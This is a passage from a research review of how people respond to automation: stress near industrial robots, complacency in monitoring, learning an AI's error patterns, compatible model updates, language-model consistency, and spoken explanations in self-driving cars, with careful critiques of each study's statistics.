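Industrial robots are a closer comparison with a car that brakes by itself, because they can startle people or hit them. *Previous notice method of robotic arm motion for suppressing threat to human* describes an experiment in which lights on the end of a robot arm came on before the arm moved towards the participant. People reported more fear and surprise when the lights gave them less notice.

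A robot can also be predictable because it always takes the same path. Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013), in *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, tested this with 28 people in virtual reality. A robot held up parts for them to inspect while they worked on a second task. The robot repeated the same movements for one group and often changed direction for the other. Both groups worked with it at 75 and 140 centimetres per second.

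People took 4.3 seconds on average to judge a part correctly when the robot's path was predictable and 4.9 seconds when it was not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Unpredictable paths seemed to slow people down without making them noticeably more anxious. When the robot moved faster, workload scores rose from 40.7 to 44.7 and anxiety rose slightly. However, the experiment was better at detecting effects of speed than of predictability, because each person experienced both speeds but only one kind of path.

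The 2017 journal article *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* also reports that unpredictability reduced performance and that higher speed raised anxiety and workload. Koppenborg led this work too, and it used the same two speeds in a similar virtual workplace, so it may not be independent evidence.

Haney, Ammons and Choi also found that fear and surprise rose with the speed of a virtual robot arm, in an experiment with 56 people who worked with it. Arai and colleagues (2010) found that people one metre from a moving robot showed more stress in the electrical activity of their skin than people 1.5 or two metres away. *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, by Bassi, Orso and colleagues (2025), reviews this study and 45 others on robots that share a workspace with people.

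These effects make it hard to isolate predictability. In another study in the review, by Dehais and colleagues, a robot handed objects to people using three kinds of movement. Skin conductance responses were largest for the movement that people found hardest to interpret, but that movement was also fast. Newer work links unpredictability more clearly to how people feel. Toyohashi University of Technology (2026) reports that people who met a mobile robot in virtual reality found its unpredictable movements unpleasant and highly arousing. The experiment used one robot in a simple space, and the university plans to test corners, narrower passages and crowds.

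*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) points out that a robot can also endanger people by startling them, even if its own motion is safe, because they may make a sudden involuntary movement. The study measured how often 29 people made such movements at different robot speeds and distances, and used the results to keep a robot's motion within a chosen level of risk.

### Robots that give feedback and make errors

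More information does not always make people calmer. Kato and Arai, in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, found that adding a voice and a light pointer to written assembly instructions increased bodily signs of stress. By contrast, Bassi and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which people reported less stress when a robot communicated through text, lights and gestures. However, that study's questionnaire was designed to measure stress over the past month, so it is poorly suited to a short session with a robot.

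The review contains more consistent evidence that control over the robot reduces stress. In one study, operators felt less stress when they could change the robot's speed, and in another, operators felt less stress when they controlled the robot by hand than when it acted autonomously.

Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, examined feedback and errors together. Eighty students took turns with a robot to build a block tower or worked simultaneously with it to guide a ball along a path by pulling strings. They received spoken cues, on-screen cues, both, or no feedback. In the ball task, the researchers also tried projecting instructions and the robot's intentions onto the workspace.

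The robot made three kinds of error: it stopped, gave late or contradictory information about its status, or moved in an unexpected but safe way, such as pulling the ball in the wrong direction. The unexpected movements, which most resemble a car braking for no visible reason, caused the largest rise in a stress index based on heartbeats and the largest fall in how safe people felt. When the robot stopped, people mainly thought it less reliable, but their bodily response lasted longer.

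Students built the tower fastest without feedback, but in the ball task the projected display gave the fastest times and the highest ratings for comfort and trust. The display also increased bodily arousal. Biton and colleagues interpret this arousal as productive engagement, although they treat similar arousal after an error as stress. Both interpretations may be right, but they cannot distinguish engagement from stress with their heart measurements. They also conclude that feedback helped trust recover after errors, but they give no figures for the recovery and no statistical tests for any of their results.

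### From shocks to software

None of these experiments measured how people respond when an ordinary program behaves unexpectedly. A shock hurts immediately, and de Berker and colleagues' participants knew that one might come every few seconds. A wrong answer from a decision aid causes no pain, may go unnoticed and may cause harm weeks later. Users can often check or ignore the answer, but the participants could not avoid the shocks. Formulas based on shocks may therefore predict which software errors people find most stressful but not how stressful they are, or they may not apply to software at all.

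Robots are closer to the systems people use at work, but they pose a threat of collision that a chatbot or a loan-screening program does not. Only 61 of the roughly 1,000 people in the studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed were identified as workers, and all but two of the studies took place in laboratories. Six studies measured stress or anxiety through heart rate variability, and five through the skin's electrical activity.

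Studies that take bodily measurements of people using unpredictable software are even rarer when the software controls no moving parts. Researchers could test the effect of predictability directly by giving two groups the same program with the same number of errors, but letting only one group learn when the errors tend to occur. Comparing the groups' skin conductance and stress ratings would show whether predictability calms people when there is no physical threat. Counting the errors each group missed would show whether the calmer group was also less watchful.

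## Experiments that vary how consistently automation behaves

Since the early 1990s, researchers have varied how consistently automation performs, mainly to find out when people supervising it miss its failures. Few measured stress, so the results mostly concern monitoring errors, trust and workload. The results also seem to conflict, since some experiments found that people monitor consistent automation poorly, while others found that people work better with automation whose errors follow a pattern.

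### Steady and alternating reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, people tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software checked the engines for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves.

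In one experiment, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose software switched.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the software behaved consistently. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them mainly when they had other work to do.

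Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". People who form an impression when they have no reason to examine it tend to keep it later, even if it has become important and is no longer accurate. Someone who watches software perform at the same level for ten minutes may decide how much attention it needs and not reconsider. If its performance keeps changing, no impression stays accurate long enough to become fixed.

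The results fit this idea but do not prove it. Failures also clustered in each bad spell, and noticing one may have reminded people to look at the engines again.

### Rare failures

Software that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than most aircraft automation. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once per session. People who were also busy with manual tasks often missed the failure, especially late in the session.

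*Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, published in 1999 by de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, tested a single automation failure. Twenty people used a driving simulator in which the car could drive itself on an automated highway. It either followed the car ahead by one second or a quarter of a second, or led a line of cars. When the system failed, the car would close to within ten centimetres of the one in front unless the driver took over the speed control.

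Only half of the drivers took over in the emergency, though with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Waard and colleagues also found that automated driving lowered bodily activation and mental effort, but drivers rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment. Some of those who did nothing may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to deal with it, which would be over-reliance rather than a failure to notice.

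Much of the early evidence came from Parasuraman and his collaborators, so replications by other researchers are especially useful. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and also found that people monitored highly reliable automation poorly. In a companion experiment, they found that complacency was more likely when people received no explanation of the automation's behaviour. Research on alarm systems has produced mixed results on how people adjust their monitoring to an alarm's reliability.

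The timing of errors can also affect trust. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, had people steer a simulated farm vehicle by hand while an imperfect system warned them of collisions. People trusted the system less and thought it less reliable if its errors were recent. Several errors close together could therefore lower trust in a system whose overall error rate has not changed. Older adults took longer to adapt to the kinds of error the system made.

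### Errors that follow a pattern

People may find a system's errors easier to handle if they can learn what form the errors take. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a video game in which 30 people defended cities from falling missiles. Software agents helped the players aim, and players could take over at any time. Each agent played three 90-second rounds.

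The two reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles on their own, and the two unreliable ones hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other missed in random directions. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. People rated their workload and their trust in each agent.

| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the person spent aiming | Workload | Trust (1 to 11) |
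|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Reliable, same direction | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random direction | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, same direction | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random direction | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

If an agent always aims too high and too far right, people can correct it by moving the crosshair down and left. This predictability helped most when the agent was reliable. People destroyed more missiles with the predictable reliable agent than with the unpredictable one, spent half as long correcting it and trusted it more. With the unreliable agents, predictability reduced workload slightly but made no difference to trust. Predictability seems to increase trust only when a system already performs well enough.

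Trust and reliance were also much more closely related than in most earlier research. Trust ratings correlated at −0.80 with the time people spent aiming for themselves, while Patton's average correlation between trust and use was 0.15. But the agents ranged from poor to perfect, so people had good reason to both distrust and override the poor ones. The correlation would probably be weaker among people who all used one system.

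The game gives little evidence about complacency, because Daronnat and colleagues let only the person fire in order to prevent it. People also saw where the agent was aiming before they fired, whereas the supervisors in the flight simulation had to look away from their other tasks to notice a failure.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Users of a decision aid need to know which cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". To study how people learn this boundary, they hired online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line, with 25 workers in each version of the task.

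An AI called Marvin advised the workers on whether each object was defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that gave them the right answer but earned them nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, a worker who accepts its answer earns on average:

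4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

Accepting therefore pays only if *p* is above 0.8. If Marvin is right about 80 of every 100 objects, a worker can profit from its answers only by knowing where the errors are. When the errors fall at random, a worker who accepts every answer earns nothing on average. When all 20 errors are on small circles, a worker who knows this can accept the other 80 answers and earn $3.20.

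Workers learned the rules behind Marvin's errors, but slowly. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to reject its answers about small red circles, then about small blue ones, and made far fewer mistakes after about 45 objects. Workers earned less when the errors followed two rules instead of one, such as mistakes on both red squares and small circles. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

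Rules with exceptions were harder to learn. In some versions, Marvin made errors on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by a rule but none of the others. The share of workers who made the best choice still rose towards 100% with practice. When Marvin made errors on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%.

The payments may explain part of this result. For objects outside the rule, accepting an answer that was right 85% of the time earned only one cent on average, and an occasional loss of 16 cents could easily discourage a worker who had found the right rule.

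Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. This probably makes the rules look easier to learn than they were. Workers in the study found out immediately whether each decision was right, but a recruiter who rejects a good applicant may never find out.

An error that follows a rule can still look random to a user whose information differs from the AI's. For example, a medical program might often fail on patients with a certain combination of test results. A doctor who doesn't see those results couldn't predict the failures.

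### Updates that move the errors

An update that improves an AI's accuracy can cause the people who use it to make more mistakes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it preserves the answers that users have learned to trust. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

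Suppose the old Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects and a worker knows exactly which ones. An update corrects 15 of its 20 errors but introduces 10 new ones, raising its accuracy to 85%. It still gets 70 of the original 80 right, so its compatibility is 87.5%. If the worker keeps accepting the same 80 answers, they earn $2.80 on the 70 correct ones and lose $1.60 on the 10 new errors. Their total falls from $3.20 to $1.20. They also gain nothing from the 15 corrections, because they still reject Marvin's answers on those objects.

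In user studies, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate but incompatible update can indeed reduce the performance of people working with the AI. They also tested standard training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they do not produce compatible updates. An AI normally learns by reducing a loss, which is a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The researchers added a penalty for new errors:

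total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much weight the developer gives to compatibility. A larger value makes new errors less likely but can limit improvement elsewhere. The developer could instead tell users what has changed, but users would then have to unlearn a habit that used to work well.

### Why the findings do not conflict

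Parasuraman and colleagues varied how steady the software's success rate was, but they did not tell anyone which malfunctions it would miss. Daronnat and colleagues compared pairs of agents that were equally successful but differed in whether their errors had a pattern. People can therefore be bad at monitoring automation with a steady success rate and still benefit when its errors are predictable.

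Whether software's misses are random or follow a pattern matters most when its supervisor has little time. Suppose the software misses 12 of 100 malfunctions and the supervisor has time to check 33. If the misses are random, the supervisor will catch about four. If all 12 are among the 20 fuel pump malfunctions, the supervisor can catch every one by checking those 20.

The tasks also differed in how much attention they left free. Bansal's workers had to make a decision about every object and had nothing else to do, like the people who caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. Bansal's results do not show that a busy supervisor would learn a pattern of errors or remember to use it. Bagheri and Jamieson's companion experiment is closer to that situation, and its finding that explanations reduced complacency is encouraging.

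Learning a pattern in the automation's errors could also make workers complacent. A worker who knows that all the errors are on small circles has good reason to stop checking large squares. If an update then causes an error on a large square, that worker may be less likely to notice it than someone who never learned the pattern.

### Remedies

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice that includes failures seems to work better. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who experienced rare failures of a decision aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment did not establish whether such training stops people from following wrong advice. The effect may also fade over long periods without failures, since trust tends to recover after a fault.

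Adding a second supervisor is not a sure solution either, because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

Designers can also hand tasks back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discussed this idea for aircraft cockpits in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (1992). Supporters of "adaptive automation", which shifts tasks between person and machine, hoped to keep automation's benefits while reducing its drawbacks. For example, pilots may lose awareness of what their systems are doing or become less able to take over.

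The best support for handing tasks back to people is the experiment Lee and See describe, in which ten minutes of manual control improved their detection of later failures. De Waard and colleagues likewise concluded that drivers who may have to take over should not have a passive role. But each handover adds work and risks human error while the automation is off. Handovers therefore make most sense in quiet periods, when the person has time for them and a mistake would do little harm.

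Figures from the 1993 experiment suggest that making automation more reliable is a better way to reduce unnoticed malfunctions than making it erratic on purpose. Software that switched between the two levels caught roughly 70% of malfunctions, and people caught 82% of the rest, so about 5% of all malfunctions went unnoticed. With software that consistently caught 88%, about 8% went unnoticed if people caught 33% of the rest. The erratic software did better by this measure, but steady software would match it by catching 92% of malfunctions, even if its supervisor stayed just as complacent. At 99%, fewer than 1% would go unnoticed.

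Some evidence favours imperfect automation. Daronnat and colleagues mention an experiment on coordination problems in which agents that were up to 30% less accurate could improve joint performance, because people were less likely to become complacent. This can work only if people catch most of the extra errors and the ones they miss do little damage. But in an experiment with alarms that sometimes missed critical events, people performed best with the most reliable alarm. Those with the least reliable one had to work harder at monitoring and did worse on another task.

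Harmless test failures are a better way to keep people alert than making the equipment less reliable. Airport security software, for example, can insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then notify the screener that they were tests. This gives the screener practice at finding rare threats.

Developers can also make a model's errors easier for users to learn. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider the pattern of a model's errors as well as its accuracy. If two models are about equally accurate, the better choice is the one whose errors follow a simpler rule with fewer exceptions. Even a slightly less accurate model may be better if its errors are simpler in this way and users therefore catch more of them.

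### How consistent language models are

Users may struggle to learn the error patterns of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. A score of 80% could mean that a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, or that it gets every question right four times out of five. Users could learn to avoid the other 20 questions in the first case, but in the second case any question may produce an error.

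Standard tests often don't show how consistently a model behaves. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes measuring this by asking models the same question in several wordings, typically seven to ten. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) instead gave models the same problems three times. The first-run scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were too close to separate with confidence, but Astra solved all 25 problems in every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them all three times. Someone who had tried each model once might have expected them to be equally dependable.

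AI models can be inconsistent even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across a group.

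Much of this drop comes from a small error rate compounding over several answers. A model that made random errors on 3% of its answers would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop still matters to users, because someone who relies on a model for a long series of easy tasks will probably encounter an error even if each answer is very likely to be right.

The errors follow a partial pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so users could catch many errors by checking answers about pictures. However, the five best models solved at least one question in every group. Errors were more common on some questions but possible on others, much like the pattern that Bansal's workers failed to learn. The best models also make few errors, so users have few chances to learn from them and little reason to keep checking.

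The test probably makes easy questions look riskier than they are. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials. They also chose questions that it would seem absurd for such a capable model to get wrong. The test therefore over-represents errors that people would not expect, and cannot measure how well people predict a model's errors in general.

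To test whether people can learn to predict a model's errors, researchers would need to have them use it for a while and then guess which of its next answers will be wrong. Bansal's experiments with coloured shapes suggest that this would be hard, but conversations offer clues that the shapes did not, such as a vague answer or a reference that does not exist. Updates may also change a model's weaknesses, so users who have learned those of an earlier version may check the wrong answers.

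## Driving-simulator experiments on cars that explain themselves

Users usually have to learn a system's weaknesses by trial and error, but a car can announce what it is about to do and why. Researchers have tested such announcements in driving simulators, and several studies measured anxiety and trust in the same people. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether explanations calm users. Giving a reason before the car acts seems to raise trust. The evidence that it reduces anxiety is mixed, and explanations that reveal mistakes can make people more anxious.

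### Announcing the action or the reason

Koo and colleagues divided their 64 students into four groups, so only about 16 heard each message. The students sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three screens and drove 12 kilometres through a city, suburbs and a highway. They controlled the steering and acceleration, but the car braked on its own when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. The voice spoke about a second before the car braked.

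The paper says that students who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", reported the best feelings, and those who heard both the action and the reason reported the worst. Two inconsistencies make this finding less secure. The paper's averages point the opposite way on the scale it defines, and it gives a p-value below 0.001, although its own test statistic implies about 0.02. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect.)

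Hearing the reason also improved students' four ratings of the car, whether or not the voice announced the action too. The researchers used these ratings as evidence of trust. Students who heard the reason gave the car 24.3 on average, and the others gave it 21.4, on a scale that seems to run to 40.

The researchers measured safe driving in six ways: collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed between the groups. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference.

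Testing six measures makes a false positive more likely. If the messages affected none of them and the measures were independent, there would still be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would appear to differ. The p-value for road edges was about 0.01, but the usual correction for six tests requires a p-value below 0.008.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they steer less carefully, and that the combined message overloads them. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers measured neither workload nor drivers' sense of responsibility. They recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone for others. The case for the reason alone is stronger, because students liked it best and the paper reports no direct test showing that they drove more safely with the combined message.

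The wording of a reason can also affect how people feel. For *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people online videos of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. The car either reported only its status or decision, added a neutral reason, or added the same reason with soothing words.

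The neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the soothing one by 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. The soothing reason produced more positive feelings than the neutral one, but it contained no extra information about the road, so it did not help people judge whether the car was right. Neither reason made people more willing to use such a car.

### Explaining before or after the car acts

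*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the timing of an explanation matters. Thirty-two people each took four rides in a simulated, fully self-driving car. Each ride lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On the others, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or gave a reason beforehand and then asked for permission to act.

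People gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained itself beforehand than on any other ride. Average trust across the rides with early and late explanations was no higher than on the silent ride. An explanation therefore seems to raise trust only if it comes in time for people to prepare.

However, the experiment does not show that the reason mattered. A typical early message, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down", combined a reason with advance notice of the action. None of the rides gave notice alone, so "Slowing down" by itself might have worked just as well.

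The trust questionnaire may also have favoured early explanations, because it asked how well people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. Seven seconds' notice would raise that rating even if people trusted the car no more in other ways. The paper also lists different events for each kind of ride, so the events could explain some of the difference.

Neither anxiety (p = 0.67) nor workload (p = 0.09) differed reliably between the rides. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so early explanations probably did not reduce anxiety by much. But people had little anxiety to reduce, with an average rating of only 2.59 out of seven, perhaps because the researchers had told them that the car could drive safely entirely on its own.

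This experiment did not find that explanations reduce anxiety more when they come before an action than after it, although Jin and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. The mistake may come from a sentence in Du and colleagues' discussion that lists lower anxiety and workload among the benefits of early explanations, contrary to their own results.

Another experiment, published in 2016 by Koo and a partly different team, did find that early explanations reduced anxiety, according to Du and colleagues' review of earlier work. Participants drove the car themselves, and an emergency system braked when a collision was imminent. Du and colleagues suggest that unexplained braking alarms someone who is driving more than someone who has handed over all control. This fits appraisal theory, which implies that a warning helps most when the person can act on it.

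Two more experiments in the same review fit the pattern for trust. In one, by Forster and colleagues, people trusted a car more when it announced its actions aloud beforehand. In the other, by Körber and colleagues, the car explained why it had asked the driver to take over, but only after the event. Drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

Having the car ask permission did not reduce anxiety either, although control usually reduces stress in experiments with animals and industrial robots. People also thought the car was less intelligent when it asked permission than when it only explained itself beforehand. Approving a sensible suggestion may not feel like much control, and asking may make a car seem unsure.

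Trust can evidently rise without anxiety falling. Across the four rides, the correlation between trust and anxiety was −0.32, so each accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the other. Some of that link may come from how people feel before the ride. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Scared to Trust?* that people's anxiety before their first simulated ride in an automated car predicted how much they trusted it afterwards. An explanation given during the ride may come too late to change that initial anxiety.

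### Explanations that reveal mistakes

An explanation lets passengers check what a car has perceived. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when passengers can hear that a car has misidentified what is in front of it. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. The car drove safely every time, and the passengers could not take control.

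On one ride, the car's explanations were vague. They called pedestrians "road users" and everything from bicycles to cars a "vehicle", and did not mention the colour of traffic lights. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, for example that the car was stopping for a cyclist. On one of these rides, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. Errors included calling a pedestrian a cyclist and reporting that a green light was switched off.

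During each ride, passengers could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterwards, they rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

| | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
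| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Of the three rides, passengers were most anxious on the one where half the specific explanations were wrong. Specific explanations with only one error made them no more anxious than vague ones. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the ratings were almost identical (4.89 and 4.93).

Passengers' wish to take over followed a slightly different pattern. It was reliably stronger on the ride with many errors than on the vague ride, but the difference between the two specific rides could be due to chance. Some passengers may have worried about the car without thinking they could drive better. The eye movements recorded by the headset did not show who was anxious.

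Each kind of explanation was given on a different route, so differences between the routes could have affected the ratings. But passengers' comments suggest that the errors were the main cause. After the ride with many errors, 25 of the 39 passengers described the explanations as implausible, compared with three after the ride with one error.

Higher anxiety is not necessarily bad here, because a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions deserves less trust. Vague explanations would keep passengers calm by hiding the errors. That may do little harm to passengers who cannot intervene, but hearing the errors would help a driver who is supposed to supervise the car realise that it needs watching.

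Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested whether wrong explanations also affect people's opinion of the driving itself. In an online study, 232 people watched simulated videos, 10 to 30 seconds long, of a self-driving car that always drove correctly. They saw each scene three times, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it might say that it was braking for a pedestrian, that it was braking for a cyclist, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

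On a scale from zero to ten, confidence in the car's driving averaged 5.16 when its explanations were correct, 3.68 when they gave the wrong reason and 2.84 when they gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason. People preferred relying on the car to taking control in 37%, 24% and 16% of cases, respectively. Confidence fell by about another half point when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

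It may be reasonable that people rated identical driving lower when the car explained it wrongly, though Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising. A short video shows only that the car handled one situation. If the car says it is merging while it brakes, its software has a fault, and viewers cannot know whether that fault affects only the voice.

Omeiza's passengers had the same difficulty. When a car calls a pedestrian a cyclist, passengers cannot tell from the explanation whether the car mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist and reported this faithfully, or recognised the pedestrian and gave a wrong explanation. In both experiments, the errors were independent of the driving, so the results show how people react to wrong explanations but not when the reaction is justified.

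The online experiment probably exaggerates the effect that wrong explanations have in everyday use. Participants saw the same scene with right and wrong explanations, which made errors obvious, but a passenger looking at a phone might not notice them. The experiment also had no version without explanations, so it is unclear whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

One way to avoid errors in a car's explanations is to include only details the car can identify reliably. Suppose 98% of a car's obstacle reports are correct, but it correctly identifies the type of obstacle in only half of those cases. The message "Obstacle ahead" would then be true 98% of the time, but a message naming the type would be true only 49% of the time. Both explain to the driver why the car is braking. The general message is therefore better for reassuring passengers, although it would not alert a supervisor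 to the car's poor recognition of obstacle types.

### How much to explain

Some drivers want more information than others. In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) held a workshop where people produced two designs for a self-driving car's display. One resembled an ordinary navigation screen, and its supporters wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency. The other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next, and its supporters thought they needed this information to develop trust.

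A car could suit both groups by giving more detail on request. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with thirty people in a simulated car that drove itself most of the time but asked them to take over for hazards such as fog and roadworks. A small humanoid robot in the car delivered the messages. It gave all the information at once on the first drive, but on the second it said only what was happening unless drivers asked for more.

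Half the drivers always received accurate information, while a third of the information given to the others was wrong. When the robot explained everything at once, the two groups obeyed its requests to take over about equally often. When it explained on request, drivers who had received wrong information obeyed less often than the others. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations led drivers to trust an unreliable robot too much.

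This conclusion depends on very few events, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. Obeying a request also may not have shown trust, since someone who distrusts an automated car has good reason to take control of it. Nor was obeying over-reliance, because the requests concerned real hazards even when some details were wrong. The two groups' stated trust did not differ reliably. Everyone experienced the full explanations first, so practice could have affected the comparison.

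The result for reaction time is clearer. Drivers who received some wrong information took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over after a request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. At 24 metres per second (about 86 kilometres per hour), a car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra time to check the road for themselves. Inaccurate explanations may therefore make people more careful but leave them less time to act.

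Most drivers made little use of the chance to ask questions. Nine of the 30 never asked for more, and only three asked about all five events. Drivers also felt they had to work harder when the robot gave less information at first, and 18 preferred to hear everything at once. Some said missing information made them uncertain and anxious, while others found the full messages distracting. A driver who has to take over within seconds has little time to ask a question, so a system that explains on request should still give the essential reason unprompted.

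The right amount of information may also depend on how risky the situation seems. Tanevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which detailed explanations of causes produced the most trust when people perceived little risk, but the least when they perceived a lot. In Jin and colleagues' video experiment, explanations had much the same effect in an emergency as in ordinary traffic, though watching a video may not feel risky enough to test whether perceived risk matters.

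In a virtual-reality study that Tanevska and colleagues describe, bodily signals and participants' comments suggested that a complete view of the car's surroundings made rides less stressful, although it took more mental effort. A display may cause less trouble than a long spoken message because people can look at it when they choose.

### Explaining possible failures before the drive

Drivers can also learn about a car's weaknesses before they set off. Two simulator experiments examined how malfunctions in a self-driving car on a motorway affect trust. The second also tested whether this advance information makes a difference.

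In the first experiment, 31 people rated their trust repeatedly during a drive. Trust dipped when the car reached its limits and asked them to take over, then recovered as the car drove on without trouble. It fell again after another such request near the end and had not recovered by the final rating. For some drivers, the car also malfunctioned, gave a signal and stopped safely at the roadside. Their trust dipped too, but by the end of the main drive it was about as high as that of drivers whose car had not malfunctioned.

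In the second experiment, some of the 47 participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced one of these stops during practice. Other participants heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

Among drivers without the explanation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 out of seven after a malfunction and then rose to 5.55. Among drivers with the explanation, it barely changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. Learning about the weakness did not noticeably reduce trust before the drive. Admitting a system's limits may therefore reduce drivers' trust less than carmakers might fear.

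But these two groups had only 11 and 12 participants. The dip in trust was statistically significant in one and not in the other, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison of the two dips would be. The experiment also combined information with practice, so either could have kept trust steady. Feeling the car stop safely once may matter more than knowing about reflections.

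Steady trust is a good result if drivers already expected that the car might fail, because they then learn little when it does. But if the explanation made them dismiss a more serious fault as another harmless reflection, their trust would be misplaced. The malfunctions in these experiments were obvious and ended safely, so drivers had no hidden danger to detect.

### What simulators and short drives leave out

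A simulated crash cannot injure anyone, which may help explain why Du's participants reported so little anxiety on any ride. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection* cites research by Johnson and colleagues in which people's heart rates were higher in real driving than in a simulator. Explanations could have a larger effect on a real road, where people have more fear to relieve, but a wrong explanation could also cause more alarm there.

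Most of the participants were young. Koo's students were between 18 and 27, and the average age was about 27 in Du's experiment, 25 in Taylor's and 24 in Kaufman's. Older drivers may need more time to understand and respond to a spoken message, just as older adults in Sanchez's farm-vehicle experiment needed longer to adapt to errors.

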